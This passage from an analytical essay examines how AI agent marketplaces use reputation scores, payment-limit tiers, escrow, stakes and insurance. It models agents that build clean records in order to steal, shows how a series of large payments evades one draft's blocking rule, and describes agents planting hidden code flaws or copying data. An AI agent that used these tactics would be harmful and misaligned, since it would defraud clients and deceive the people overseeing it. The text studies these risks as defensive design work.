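| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 7 days | 7 days |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 14 days | 30 days |
| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 30 days | 90 days |

At L4, an agent could send $15,000 to an accomplice in one payment. The payment draft flags any payment above five times the agent's average and deducts five points, but it doesn't require the platform to stop the payment. It does require blocking when an agent makes three payments within an hour that each exceed 85% of its limit. At L4 that threshold is $42,500, so five payments of $40,000 would reach the daily maximum without triggering the rule.

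Sharif acknowledges that a patient adversary could reach L4 after 60 days or more, but argues that running an honest operation for that long may cost more than the fraud would earn. That seems unlikely for a competent agent, which makes money while it waits. The agent in the running example would earn about $1,200 in 60 days. ATTP raises the minimum to 128 days. Its last promotion also requires 500 successful actions without an anomaly and what appears to be a manual attestation by the agent's owner, who may be the person planning the theft. ATTP recommends keeping the old limits for 24 hours after each promotion.

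The limits make more sense against the threat that Sharif mainly describes, a stranger who steals an honest agent's credentials. The thief is likely to behave differently from the agent, and the daily limit caps the loss until the owner notices. The drafts also apply a combined limit to all agents with the same owner.

*SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, proposes a score that marketplaces can use to choose agents and set escrow amounts. In the March 2026 text, the required escrow falls to about 44% of the full amount at a score of 700 and to 25% at the maximum of 1,000. If full escrow for a job were $15,000, an agent with the maximum score would need only $3,750, leaving $11,250 without that protection.

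All these designs can save money, and they reward good conduct more strongly than a better ranking alone. An agent that expects a lot of future business has that business to lose as well as its stake. If *V* is the value of that business and a caught thief loses all of it, the necessary stake falls to

*S* ≥ *G*/*d* − *V*

For an agent with a long series of $15,000 jobs ahead, *V* was $148,500 in the earlier calculation. If the marketplace checks every job, this agent needs no stake, and requiring one wastes its capital. For the agent with 300 clean $20 jobs, *V* is $198, so its reputation can replace at most $198 of the stake.

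But the marketplace sees only an agent's record and cannot see *V*, which is almost zero for an agent about to leave the market. A discount based on reputation is therefore largest for the agents with the best records, including those that built their records to exploit them.

An insurer could provide the savings without passing this risk to the client. Hu and Rong suggest insurance pools for agents. An insurer could deposit the $15,000 on an agent's behalf and use the agent's reputation to set the premium. If it misjudged the agent, the insurer would bear the loss. In the imaginary market described earlier, 5.9% of the agents with 300 clean jobs would steal on a large one, so a fair premium without any checks would be about $880, more than half of the $1,500 profit. A check before payment would be much cheaper, so the insurer would have good reason to require one.

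### Ranking also moves value

A serious objection to separation is that ranking agents by reputation also moves value. Suppose two agents compete for ten $15,000 jobs, each with a profit of $1,500, and the higher-ranked agent gets nine of them. It earns $13,500 and the other earns $1,500. The $12,000 difference is nearly as much as the gain from one theft, even though nobody used the score to release money or waive a check.

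Ranking also increases exposure. More clients hire the agent at the top of the list, so it has more open jobs and more money it could take, as in the model by Gatta and colleagues. Even using a score to decide whom to check first affects who can steal. If the marketplace can run only 50 checks, checking doubtful agents leaves fewer checks for trusted ones.

Even if reputation is kept separate from decisions that move value, scores still have to affect who earns money. If an agent didn't lose business because of a bad score, it would have no future income to protect, and the score would serve no purpose.

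Keeping reputation apart from decisions that move value can mean setting a known limit on the loss from any decision based on a score. If a client picks the top-ranked agent, and that agent has a $500 cap and no stake, it can steal at most $500, however misleading its score is. If the agent also has a $500 stake that reliably refunds the client, the client loses mostly time. The equivalent for checks is a minimum rate that no score can lower, and a check before payment on every job above a certain value.

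On this reading, Sharif's drafts differ from the separation principle in degree. They also set limits, and they rule out unlimited access for any agent. But an agent can raise its daily limit from $50 to $200,000 through its score and some waiting, without collateral. A more cautious rule would let reputation raise the limit only as far as the future business at risk can justify. For the agent in the running example, that is a single job of about $220, the size at which the $198 gain from theft equals the value of its future business. Anything larger would need escrow, a stake or a check before payment. Even a $220 job is safe only if the agent intends to stay, so the client has to be able to afford losing that amount.

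A cap on each decision doesn't limit the total loss. If 1,000 clients each rely on a misleading score and risk $500, they can lose $500,000 together unless the cap also applies to the total across all jobs with the same owner. A cap also doesn't help honest agents who lose business to a rival with bought ratings. If the rival takes 100 ordinary jobs from them, they lose $200 in profit. Only a score that is more accurate and harder to manipulate can reduce that loss.

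### What separation means for newcomers

Keeping reputation apart from decisions that move value makes it easier to hire an agent without a record. If the client pays only after a reliable check, the client loses some time and the price of the check when an agent delivers rubbish, whether that agent is new or established. A newcomer can also deposit a stake instead of spending months on small jobs to build a record.

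But a stake favours agents with rich owners. Hu and Rong warn that high requirements could concentrate the market, and recommend deposits that start small and rise with the possible harm. Chishti and colleagues list higher stakes, demonstration tasks and sandboxed tasks (done in an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage) as ways for newcomers to start, but leave the right balance open. For a newcomer without capital, escrow with a low cap seems better, because the newcomer has to wait but doesn't need savings.

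Newcomers still need a way onto the shortlist, because a marketplace that always shows the highest scores first gives them few chances to earn a score. It could reserve, say, 5% of its $20 jobs for randomly chosen newcomers. The cap makes this affordable, because a newcomer can take at most $20 from each job.

### Work that nobody can check in time

All the tools except the cap depend on somebody finding out whether the agent did what it promised. For some work, nobody can find out before the payment is due. A client may not know for years whether a business strategy was good, and two experts may disagree even then. Cryptographic proofs don't solve this, because they show only that the agent followed certain steps. Hu and Rong point out that an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful policy.

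Reputation is most useful for this kind of work, because there is so little other evidence. The client can still limit how much depends on reputation. It could pay for a $15,000 strategy in monthly instalments and stop if it loses confidence, or hold back part of the fee until some results are in. It can also check the parts that have a right answer, such as whether the agent's sources exist and its calculations are correct. None of this would show that the advice is good, so the client should risk no more than it can afford to lose.

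The fee may also be much smaller than the possible damage. An agent with write access to a company's code could plant a hidden flaw during a $20 job, and an agent that has copied confidential data can't return it. A $500 cap on payments wouldn't limit the damage in either case. The client has to limit the agent's access, for example by giving it a copy of the code without any passwords or customer data, and by having somebody review each change before it goes live. If the agent can't do the job without access that could cause an irreversible loss, and that loss would be more than the client could bear, no reputation score justifies granting it.
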